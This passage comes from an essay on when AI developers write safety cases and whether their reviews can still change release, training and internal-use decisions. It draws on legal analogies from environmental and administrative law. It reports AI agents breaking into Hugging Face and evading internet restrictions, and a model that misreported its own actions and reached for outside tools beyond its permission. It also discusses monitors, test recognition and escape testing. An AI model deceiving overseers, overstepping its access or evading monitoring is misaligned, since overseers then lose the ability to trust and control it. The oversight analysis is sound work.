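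This schedule can leave a long gap between a model's release and the first report that covers it. If a report covers Anthropic's models as of March 1 and comes out on March 31, it won't include a model released on March 2. The next report may not appear until September 30, almost seven months after that release. Anthropic would presumably publish a system card for the model in the meantime, but the overall judgment about whether the benefits justify the risks could wait until the September report.

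The policy has two exceptions. Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any covered by its published risk analyses. It also promises one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. Because Anthropic makes that determination itself, it has some control over the deadline.

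Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' models already posing similar risks, the board and the trust must approve it themselves. When outside reviewers take part, Anthropic gives them the report within a week of giving it to the board and asks for public comments within 30 days, so their comments will usually arrive after the executives have decided. Anthropic says it will try to move toward having the outside review finished before the board's review, and may require this later.

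In each report, Anthropic must also review the decisions it has made since the previous report to use a model internally. It must explain how it made them and whether they still appear reasonable given new information. This promise is unusual and useful, though it leaves Anthropic to judge its own decisions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on unreleased models and on the company's review before internal deployment. It also covers Mythos 5, whose system card Anthropic had published in June.

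Anthropic previously loosened a deadline in October 2024, when it disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month limit and extended the limit to six months. It argued that the extra days had improved its elicitation and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work. The argument is plausible, since a short deadline can lead to evaluations that underestimate a model's capabilities, and the company admitted in the same disclosure that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques.

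Outside readers of the rewritten policy have focused on how firm its promises are. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic does not treat the goals in its new safety roadmap as hard commitments, although the company says that missing them would reflect poorly on it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. The policy does leave this to the company in most cases. The main exception is that when Anthropic significantly redacts a report on a "highly capable" model, it must send the report to at least one outside reviewer.

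That exception may already matter. Under the policy, a model is highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which the company can also meet by expecting AI to double the normal rate of progress. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic warned in documents for its stock market listing that it might be nearing this threshold. The November 10 version treated the threshold as reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. Between those dates, METR published a review of Anthropic's internal data, which concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Replying to the review, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised the company's own report on its standing against the policy "in the coming weeks", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating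 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Investors and readers of METR's review therefore had important information before Anthropic published its own assessment.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires systems with "High" capability to have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before they are deployed. Systems with "Critical" capability also need such safeguards during development. OpenAI must therefore judge whether the safeguards are sufficient before release, but the announcement sets no date by which outsiders can read the reasons for that judgment.

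In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November OpenAI described the stage-by-stage reviews it now requires and said it had introduced safety cases. It said its Safety Advisory Group "may" review each stage's determinations, which leaves open who reviews them when the group does not. OpenAI had earlier called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" in a document on training that Mowshowitz quotes.

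Google DeepMind's promise comes closest to what safety engineers ask for. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets critical capability levels, which are thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, and the company makes the model generally available only after an internal governance body finds the case adequate. The company is then supposed to update the case as it learns more from testers and threats. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also reviews a safety case before large-scale internal use.

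However, this review applies only after the company concludes that the model has reached the threshold. The review is also private, so the public can't tell from the April 16 date of Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card how thoroughly Google reviewed the model before March 25.

### How outsiders scored the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to establish what companies had committed to. In December 2025 they scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyzes them, what it does about them, and who is responsible. The researchers gave a supporting quotation and reasons for each score.

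Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The researchers calculated that a company matching the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where such a company would score 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. Companies could close much of that gap without any advance in AI research, because other industries already know how to set up audits and appoint risk officers. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

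Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and they often didn't make clear who had the final decision. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders can't easily predict what a company will do or tell whether it kept its word. If a company promises an assessment "as appropriate", nobody can show that the assessment was late. Some companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification, so a critic has to know which version was in force on the day of a release to say whether the company broke its commitments.

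The researchers acknowledge that the scores have limits. They assessed documents, which may not match what companies do, and they looked more for the presence of a commitment than for its quality. Many of the scores depend on judgment. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by one of the researchers, so a company that manages risk well in some other way could score badly. Anthropic has rewritten its framework since the scoring, and OpenAI has begun to. A score of 18 percent is good evidence that a typical framework promised little that outsiders could enforce, but weaker evidence about how carefully the company reviewed its models.

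### Releases that a review changed

The dates in the table don't show whether the release decision was still open when the document was written. Two companies that each publish a system card on release day would both have a 0 in the table. Executives at one might have waited for the card and would have postponed the launch if the results had been bad. Executives at the other might have announced the date a month earlier, so that staff had to work through the night to finish the card in time. Delayed and cancelled releases are better evidence that the decision was open, because something in the review must have been able to change the plan.

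OpenAI's decision on September 28, 2026, not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the model's two faults, deception and overstepping its permission. It wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes reached for outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing. OpenAI said the decision was separate from its pause, the week before, in training its most capable models.

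OpenAI was under heavy competitive pressure when it stopped this planned release because of tests of the model's behavior. Its decision was therefore still open at a late stage, at least for this model. As far as the public knows, test results and researchers' objections were enough to stop the release without a finished safety case.

The cancellation is weaker evidence about OpenAI's reviews in general for two reasons. OpenAI gave up relatively little by cancelling, because GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month and customers already had a strong, recent model. There were also both safety and product-quality reasons to cancel. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the "normal course" of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. In November OpenAI cited the same decision as an example of holding a model back to meet its safety standards.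 Both descriptions can be true, because an agent that misreports its own actions is unsafe and also annoying to work with. A harder test of the reviews would be a model that customers love but that fails a safety test they would never notice.

In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had critical hacking ability, which would make the model more useful to some customers and more dangerous. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements and said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organizations to evaluate the model's hacking abilities before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In September, OpenAI released a version of Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests. The review seems to have changed the conditions of the release but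 did not prevent it.

Other cases are harder to interpret. Google released Gemini 3 Deep Think in December 2025 "after delays for safety evaluations", according to *AI Roundup 147*. The delay shows that Google was willing to wait for the evaluations, but not that it would have acted on a bad result. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that in February 2025, days before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of Anthropic's safety team told chief executive Dario Amodei that without the right safeguards the model could help people create bioweapons. Anthropic released the model later that month. Staff were evidently free to take a last-minute objection to the person who could act on it. But a company that learns of such a problem days before a launch has little time to do anything except postpone.

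On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would pause the general release of new frontier models and postpone the start of training for the next one. He described the delays as costly. The company had listed its shares on the stock market eleven days earlier, which makes the decision harder to dismiss as a gesture. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the training delay a proactive step, not a response to a specific risk. These decisions show that Anthropic's leaders can change the schedule, but not that a safety document on a particular model has ever led them to do so.

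Cancellations and delays also give a biased picture, because outsiders hear about a review mainly when it disrupts a public plan. When a review ends in approval, outsiders see a release and a system card whether or not the reviewers could have blocked the release. To find out whether they could have, outsiders would need records that developers rarely publish: when the company set the launch date, which version the reviewers tested, what they objected to, and who had the authority to stop the release.

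## Safety cases before training and internal use

A review just before release comes too late to prevent harm a model does while its developer is still training or testing it. By 2026 several developers had reported break-ins or other harm of this kind. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, so a pre-release review would not have prevented the break-in.

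Other risks arise before release. A thief can steal a model's weights even if the developer never meant to sell access to the model. A developer may also use a new model to produce training data for its successor or to grade the successor's answers, and the successor could inherit any hidden fault in the new model. OpenAI wants training teams to be able to trace every such use of a misaligned model and undo the effects, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

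Safety researchers and developers had considered this period before the break-in. Buhl and colleagues wrote their 2024 paper mainly with internal deployment in mind, and the policies that METR compared typically provided for tests during training. OpenAI's rule requiring safeguards during the development of Critical models applied "irrespective of deployment plans". But OpenAI did not conclude that any model might be Critical until August 7, 2026, weeks after the break-in, so in July the rule did not yet apply to any model. A duty that begins at a capability threshold doesn't cover harm that a model does below the threshold, or before anyone notices it has crossed it.

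### The August pause

OpenAI's first response was to stop running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. Some resumed under new controls, and others needed further changes. In mid-August a significant number of workloads involving Astra had still not resumed, and the company was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

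In the same August 18 announcement, OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the hold on its largest planned run. It restarted that run on August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. The smaller runs and evaluations in the meantime were meant to test the safeguards and give more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model acts as its developers intend. Doing the smaller runs first was right, because they cost less to abandon. But OpenAI didn't specify in the announcement what result would have kept the large run on hold, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the test was.

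OpenAI also adopted a rule for when its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule treats doubt as a reason to pause, as a safety case should. But OpenAI allows up to 30 minutes for the alert to go out, so an agent could continue for about an hour after the system first detected the likely violation.

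Before the incident, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The company estimates that this adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

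### How OpenAI approves a training run

In September another agent slipped through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and the company again paused training on its most capable models. On September 28 it published guidelines for deciding whether such training should go ahead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. A detailed account by a Chinese financial journalist, Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure roughly as follows:

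1. Before starting or continuing a run, the training team writes an argument that the run is safe. It covers how the team trains the model to behave, how it confines the model, and how it monitors what the model does.
2. Another team member writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and giving an independent assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Several senior leaders review the case, including the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
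4. The senior leaders in charge of the run are accountable for the case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.
5. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company puts into action a plan to pause every related run.
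6. After a serious incident, researchers investigate the cause and keep employees informed. The company notifies affected outsiders as soon as possible, and when the investigation ends it publishes the findings and the changes it has made.

Giving each reviewer a veto can make a fatal flaw in a safety case much less likely to get through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three reviewers has an even chance of spotting the flaw. It would get through half the time if stopping the run took two objections, but only one time in eight if it took one. This assumes that the reviewers judge independently, but three executives who read the same document and want the same model will tend to miss the same things. Mowshowitz would also give a veto to the board and to technical staff, so that the power to refuse isn't concentrated at one level of management.

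OpenAI's dissenter gets a written reply, and the senior leaders then decide. The red team in AISI's scheme has more power, because it can send a case back to its writer. OpenAI's process could still work well if the leaders read both the objection and the reply, since a weak reply to a good objection is easy to recognize. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the board, can also see the cases, and auditors are supposed to get enough access to check them.

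Making named leaders accountable provides something like the risk owner that Feakins and colleagues wanted. Performance reviews are a blunt way to do it, because a leader whose bonus depends on having no serious incidents has a reason to prevent them but also to argue that an incident wasn't serious.

The plan to pause when a new problem appears may be the most valuable part of the procedure. If a new test score undermined an approved safety case, as in the earlier hacking example, staff following OpenAI's guidelines would stop the affected runs before revising the case. In many companies, the work would continue while people discussed whether the problem mattered.

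OpenAI says that it is still putting these guidelines into practice and expects to change them. It describes full safety cases as something to work towards, because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. Its leaders may therefore approve a training run based on an argument they know is incomplete. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express points out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They don't cover pretraining either, so the company already has a capable model by the time anyone has to write a case.

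The stage-by-stage reviews that OpenAI described on November 18 cover both internal and external deployment. At each stage, staff evaluate the model and its safeguards, and ask whether the protections together are enough for what the model can do and what it can access. They also measure how easily monitors can detect bad behavior from the model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes out its plan to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't, even if both cheat equally often. Monitorability is therefore a sensible condition for internal use, where the company relies on monitoring to catch what its tests missed.

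Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments focus on models in training and internal use, which should give outsiders some evidence before a release. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will test whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

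Together these claims outline a safety case for internal use, and they depend on one another. A clean record of internal use is weak evidence if the models could have hidden their reasoning. Apollo plans to publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence but not findings that are merely unfavorable. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but says it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

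### Anthropic postpones pretraining

Anthropic's delay concerned the earlier decision of whether to start pretraining. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI, including whether they hold a model back "when something looks wrong". He still thinks halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but argues that companies need to go slowly enough to develop AI safely.

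Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. It wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve alignment, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller-scale research continues, which will make up for some of the lost time. In effect, Anthropic judged that it couldn't yet make an adequate safety case for training the next generation. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company had decided to require a higher standard for that training than it met at the time.

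A developer can make that judgment before a model exists because it can already inspect the buildings, networks, software and procedures that will protect the model. Anthropic has transferred dozens of technical staff to safety-related work, with more than 100 to follow. It has also found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Finding that many problems shows that the work was needed, but not how many remain or how serious the worst of them are.

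Anthropic is also testing a waiting period for internal use. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, staff may not use the model for research aimed at making the next generation more capable. They may use it for security and safety research once the company has found it safe for internal use. The delay gives human researchers time to learn how the new model behaves before it helps build its successor. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects to the company deciding which research counts as safety work. Much research on making a model more reliable also makes it more useful.

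Anthropic's policy on risk assessment is weaker than the measures its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now recommends. The policy allows 30 days to analyze a riskier internal model, so staff may already be using the model when the analysis appears. Amodei wants every frontier developer to assess alignment, monitoring and security each time it begins to train a new model or use one internally, and he includes this in his proposals for legislation. He presents Anthropic's own new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

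Tech Trenches also complains that outsiders can't verify the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. This is largely right, but the same article includes some evidence that the delay is real. In a stock market filing on October 26, Anthropic told investors that it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The company therefore made the decision before its shares were on sale, and at least five weeks before Amodei's essay presented it to the public.

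### Evidence about a model that doesn't exist

Before pretraining, there is no model to test, so developers have to base the safety case on a forecast of what the model will be like, the safeguards they will have in place during training, and the rules for stopping the run. Each can be good evidence under some conditions.

This example of a forecast uses invented numbers. A developer has trained three models by the same method, each with twice the computing power of the one before, and they solve 10, 14 and 18 percent of a set of dangerous hacking tasks. The next model will use four times as much computing power as the third, which is two more doublings. At four points per doubling, the developer predicts a score of 26 percent. Its framework requires stronger safeguards at 40 percent, so the developer argues that its existing ones will be enough.

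The strength of this argument depends on facts that a reader can check. It rests on only three models, and a longer series close to the same line would be more convincing. The training method has to stay the same, because a new model that gets far more practice at coding may not follow the old trend. The evaluators must also have drawn out the earlier models' best performance, or the whole line will be too low. It helps a great deal if the developer wrote down forecasts before its previous runs. If the worst of those forecasts was off by 6 points, the conclusion would survive a similar error here, which would give 32 percent. It would not survive an error of 15 points, which would give 41 percent.

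Even a good record offers little protection against abilities that appear suddenly. Researchers have seen in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, emerge fully within a fivefold increase in computing power, and the planned run in the example is a fourfold increase. An early version of OpenAI's framework dealt with this by calling for new tests after every doubling of effective computing power, which takes better algorithms into account. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a response to that version, observes that evaluators should also set their thresholds to allow for other people getting more out of a model than the evaluators can demonstrate.

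Stopping rules can compensate for a doubtful forecast if they pause training when results depart from it. In the example, the developer should expect a score of about 22 percent when the run has used half its computing power. (A real forecast would need a correction, because a half-trained large model isn't quite the same as a finished smaller one.) Suppose that staff test a saved copy at that point and it scores 31 percent. A rule that stops the run only at 40 percent would let it continue, even though the score is 9 points above the forecast and the argument for starting the run depended on that forecast. A better rule would pause the run as soon as a result fell outside a range that the developer had written down in advance. Without such a range, staff could decide afterwards that 31 percent was close enough.

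A model's behavior is harder to forecast than its capabilities. GPT-6.1 Astra, for instance, was more deceptive than its predecessor, so the earlier model's good conduct would have been a poor guide. A more capable model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track test recognition and set levels of it that would block a run. The smaller runs OpenAI used in August could probably reveal faults in its training methods, but they were weaker evidence that the largest run would produce an honest model.

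A developer can test safeguards before the run, using the models it already has. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its research systems, which provides good evidence about models of that strength but weaker evidence about a stronger one. A developer can also replay old failures. After a model built for long tasks misbehaved during internal use, OpenAI reran some of the same situations with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. The company judged all the actions they missed to be of low severity. Such a replay shows that the safeguards work against known failures, but a new model may fail in new ways.

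A forecast is good enough for a modest step along a well-measured trend, with a wide margin and frequent tests. As the step gets larger, the safety case has to depend more on safeguards and on staff being able to stop in time. Pausing a run can't undo some harms, such as the theft of model weights, so the safeguards against them must be adequate before the run begins. Anthropic's reason for delaying is therefore a good one.

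### Do the lists add up to a safety case?

Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI would be "miles ahead" of current practice if it fully carried out its guidelines, but that the result still wouldn't be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about the habit of listing risks. Such a list, like the insulin pump's hazard log, may leave something out. OpenAI's guidelines do address whether the list of remaining risks is complete, and a good dissenter may add some that the training team overlooked. Neither can guarantee much about a model that might find methods its developers haven't thought of.

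He would also count it as an incident when a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard blocks the attempt or the model gives up for strategic reasons. This seems right, because if only successful escapes counted, a run with 50 blocked attempts would have the same clean record as a run with none, even though the first is much stronger evidence that the model is misaligned.

Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that OpenAI assumes reinforcement learning must go ahead and tries to minimize incidents, whereas people outside the company expect a guarantee that training won't interfere with anyone else's systems. He considers it OpenAI's problem if it can't give that guarantee. Mowshowitz is less strict. He would accept some expected damage if it were limited and the company could and did pay for it, but not if it could be catastrophic. Under either view,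 a training team would have to describe its precautions and also estimate how bad the worst outcome could be for outsiders.

David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and has since left the company, doubts that rules are enough. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with redundancy and slow, careful planning, and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next prevents this. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. OpenAI did both in 2026, which supports its reply. But it paused training in August and September only after its agents had got past their restrictions, and the purpose of a safety case before training is to find such weaknesses before an agent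 does.

Anthropic acted without an incident, but its public argument also has a gap. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks Amodei for a "much better safety case". Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz says Amodei does not explain why he believes this or how Anthropic would discover that he was wrong.

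## How law decides that a decision was already settled

Courts have long had to decide whether officials assessed a plan before adopting it or wrote the assessment afterwards to justify it. Outsiders reading an AI developer's safety case face much the same problem, but a judge can often see the contracts, emails and minutes. Lawyers call it predetermination when decision-makers close their minds before the assessment reaches them. A post hoc rationalization is a justification devised after a decision but presented as the reason for it. The rules against both mostly bind public bodies, and whether a legislature could apply them to private companies is a separate question.

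### A promise to the whalers

In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions. An agency often starts with a short environmental assessment. If the assessment finds that the effects will be significant, the agency must write a much longer environmental impact statement. NEPA doesn't prescribe an outcome, so an agency that has properly studied the harm may still go ahead. The study can protect the environment only by influencing the decision, which it can't do if the decision is already settled.

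The Ninth Circuit's *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000) concerned the Makah, a tribe in Washington state that wanted to hunt gray whales again after a break of seventy years. An 1855 treaty protected the tribe's right to hunt, but it also needed a quota from the International Whaling Commission, and in 1995 it asked the US government to help it get one. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) handled the request:

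- In March 1996 NOAA signed an agreement with the tribe, promising to propose a quota to the commission and to help manage the hunt.
- In June 1996 the government made the proposal, then withdrew it because it lacked the votes.
- In June 1997 a lawyer for the hunt's opponents complained that nobody had assessed its effects. NOAA agreed to write an assessment and published a draft 28 days later.
- On October 13, 1997, NOAA signed a new agreement with the tribe.
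- On October 17 it issued the final assessment, which found no significant effect.
- On October 18 the commission met, and it went on to approve the quota.

The judges ruled two to one that the assessment came too late. An agency must prepare it before making an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources", and they held that NOAA had made one by signing the contract in March 1996. NOAA could have made its promise conditional on the assessment. Because it hadn't, it might have had to break the contract if the assessment had found a significant effect.

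The assessment contained some of the best evidence against the agency. It described whether to support the tribe as a decision still to be made, although NOAA had promised that support more than a year earlier. It also warned that any sign of the government withdrawing its support would probably lead to a difficult dispute with the tribe. The judges thought the earlier promise had very likely slanted the assessment, but they did not rule on whether its contents were wrong.

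NOAA could still adjust how the tribe would hunt when it was already bound to support the hunt. The 1997 agreement confined the hunt to the open ocean, apparently to spare a small group of whales that spend the summer near the coast. An AI developer could be in the same position if its reviewers can add a filter to a model but can't stop the launch.

The court told NOAA to suspend the agreement and begin a new assessment. The judges worried that the agency would simply repeat its conclusion, so they said that if the case came back, the government would have to prove that it had been objective. The dispute came back in the Ninth Circuit's *Anderson v. Evans*, where opponents challenged the government for approving the hunt without a full environmental impact statement, and the court required one.

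### The American rules since 2025

The judges in *Metcalf* relied partly on regulations by the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, which barred agencies from using an impact statement to justify decisions they had already made. The council withdrew all its NEPA regulations in 2025. In its final rule, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), it explains that it has no authority to bind other agencies now that the president has revoked the 1977 order the regulations were based on.

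NEPA itself remains in force, including amendments Congress made in 2023, and agencies now follow it through their own procedures, such as the new manual NOAA issued in June 2025. The test of an irreversible commitment has less legal support than before, because the Ninth Circuit derived it by interpreting the withdrawn regulations. But the phrase also appears in the statute, which requires agencies to describe any such commitment of federal resources that a project would involve. *Metcalf* remains a precedent in the western states the Ninth Circuit covers, though judges elsewhere have less reason than before to follow it.

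The Supreme Court has also told judges to give agencies substantial deference over environmental reviews. ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* summarizes the 8–0 decision of May 2025, which held that the agency reviewing an 88-mile railway in Utah did not have to study separate projects that the railway might encourage. The dispute was about what a review must cover, not when the agency must do it, so an agency that signs a contract before doing its review can't rely on *Seven County* alone.

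*Seven County* matters more for what happens after a court finds a fault. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* points out that a court may send a review back to the agency without cancelling the project. The justices suggested that an approval can stand unless there is reason to think a fuller review might have led the agency to refuse. This is hard to reconcile with the rule against predetermination, because the more firmly an agency has made up its mind, the less likely a better review is to change it, and the stronger the agency's argument for keeping the approval. A court could avoid this result by treating a late review as a different kind of fault from an incomplete one, but *Seven County* doesn't require it to.

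### A quarry and a wind farm

European law requires authorities to assess a project that is likely to have significant environmental effects before they consent to it. A 1985 directive set this rule, and its 2011 replacement left it unchanged. The rule is harder to apply when authorities give consent in stages.

*Wells* (2004), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Communities, concerned an English quarry permitted in 1947. Delena Wells bought a house between the quarry's two halves in 1984, when the quarry had long been dormant. The owners later wanted to reopen it, and a 1991 law required them to get new conditions approved first. The government set 54 conditions in 1997, and the local authority settled the remaining details in 1999. Nobody considered whether the quarry needed an environmental assessment. The British government argued that the real decision was made in 1947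 and the rest was detail.

The judges disagreed, because without the new approvals the owners would have had no right to dig. They also said that, as a general rule, if a later decision can only fill in details within limits set by an earlier one, the authority must assess the project's effects at the earlier decision. It may leave an effect for the later stage only if nobody could identify it before then. For an AI developer, the same rule would mean examining the foreseeable dangers of a training run before it starts, and leaving for the release review only those that nobody could identify until the model was trained.

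The court held in *Wells* that an authority that failed to carry out the assessment must do what it can to correct the failure, which may include suspending or revoking the consent. The Irish government later relied on this holding to argue that it could assess projects after construction.

Ireland lost *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (2008) in the Court of Justice of the European Union. The case was partly about a wind farm at Derrybrien in County Galway. The developer built on a mountainside where the peat was up to 5.5 meters deep, and its environmental statements did not examine whether the soil was stable. In October 2003 a mass of peat slid from the site into a river and killed about 50,000 fish. Ireland argued that the construction methods had caused the landslide and that no assessment could have foreseen it, which is hard to accept given that omission.

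Irish law let a developer build first and apply afterwards for "retention permission", which had the same legal effect as ordinary permission. The judges accepted that a country may regularize an unlawful project, provided this remains exceptional and doesn't help anyone avoid the rules. But they held that an assessment of a finished project is not equivalent to one made before consent. They were also concerned that developers who know they can get permission later have less reason to check whether they need an assessment at all.

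Eleven years after the first Derrybrien judgment, Ireland had still not assessed the wind farm's environmental impact. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Ireland is ordered to pay pecuniary penalties* (2019), which announced the second judgment, explains that the duty continued even though the turbines were running. The assessment had to cover past as well as future harm, and it could lead the authorities to change or withdraw the consents. Ireland objected that the time for challenging the consents had passed and that the operator was entitled to rely on them. The court replied that a consent isn't automatically lawful once the deadline for challenging it has passed. It fined Ireland €5 million, plus €15,000 a day until it complied.

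The Irish planning board refused consent on February 4, 2022. According to the Department of Housing, Local Government and Heritage's *European Commission confirms closing of Derrybrien infringement case*, this refusal satisfied the European Commission, and the daily fines stopped. They had run for 815 days and brought the total penalty to just over €17 million. The owner, ESB (2022), announced that it would decommission all 70 turbines.

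Derrybrien shows that a very late assessment can still lead to a refusal, even when the project is complete and its owner wants to keep it. The planning board did not own the turbines, and Ireland was paying a daily penalty for the lack of a proper assessment. Without those two conditions, approval would have been easier. The board couldn't undo the landslide. RTÉ reports that the board blamed early construction work for unacceptable effects on the environment, which later work on the site had not made acceptable.

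### Reasons that arrive after the decision

American courts apply the same rule, from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), whether an agency weighed the right things at the right time but explained itself badly, or had a poor reason and found a better one after someone sued.

A court must judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave for it at the time. In one Supreme Court case, managers of a utility company had bought its preferred shares while the company was reorganizing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let them exchange those shares for shares in the new company, although other investors could. It based its order on principles about managers' duties that it believed courts had already established. The Supreme Court found that those principles did not forbid the purchases. The SEC's lawyers then argued that the agency's own experience of reorganizations justified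 the order, but the justices refused to consider this because the SEC had not relied on that experience when it made the order.

The SEC reconsidered the case, issued essentially the same order on the basis of its experience, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947. Although the managers arguably gained nothing from four more years of litigation, the SEC itself had to adopt the new reasoning, which its lawyers could not do for it, and a court could then review that reasoning.

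*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) sets out more exactly what an agency can do when its first explanation falls short. In September 2017 the department decided to end DACA, a program that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the country as children. Its main reason was that the program was unlawful. A judge found the explanation inadequate and gave the department time to respond. In June 2018 a new secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a memorandum that defended the 2017 decision and added several policy reasons.

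Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a majority of five, said the department had two options. It could explain its 2017 reasons more fully without adding new ones, or it could make a new decision for any reasons it liked, provided it followed all the procedures for a new decision. Nielsen had chosen to defend the 2017 decision, so the Court disregarded her new reasons. The Court then set that decision aside because the department had not considered keeping the protection from deportation without the program's other benefits, or how much people had come to rely on the program.

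Justice Kavanaugh objected that the rule should only stop lawyers from inventing reasons in court, so it should not apply to Nielsen, who headed the department. Roberts replied that late reasons from an agency also force its opponents and the courts to "chase a moving target". Roberts has the stronger argument, at least where the question is whether someone made the original decision properly. An agency head who defends a predecessor's decision during a lawsuit has nearly as strong a motive to find new reasons as the agency's lawyers.

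The same choice would clarify what a late safety case can prove. Anthropic published its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 five months after releasing the model. The report could support a fresh decision in October to keep offering the model, if the company was really willing to withdraw it, but a reader would need documents from May to know what the company's leaders had relied on when they released it.

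### Equality duties in Britain

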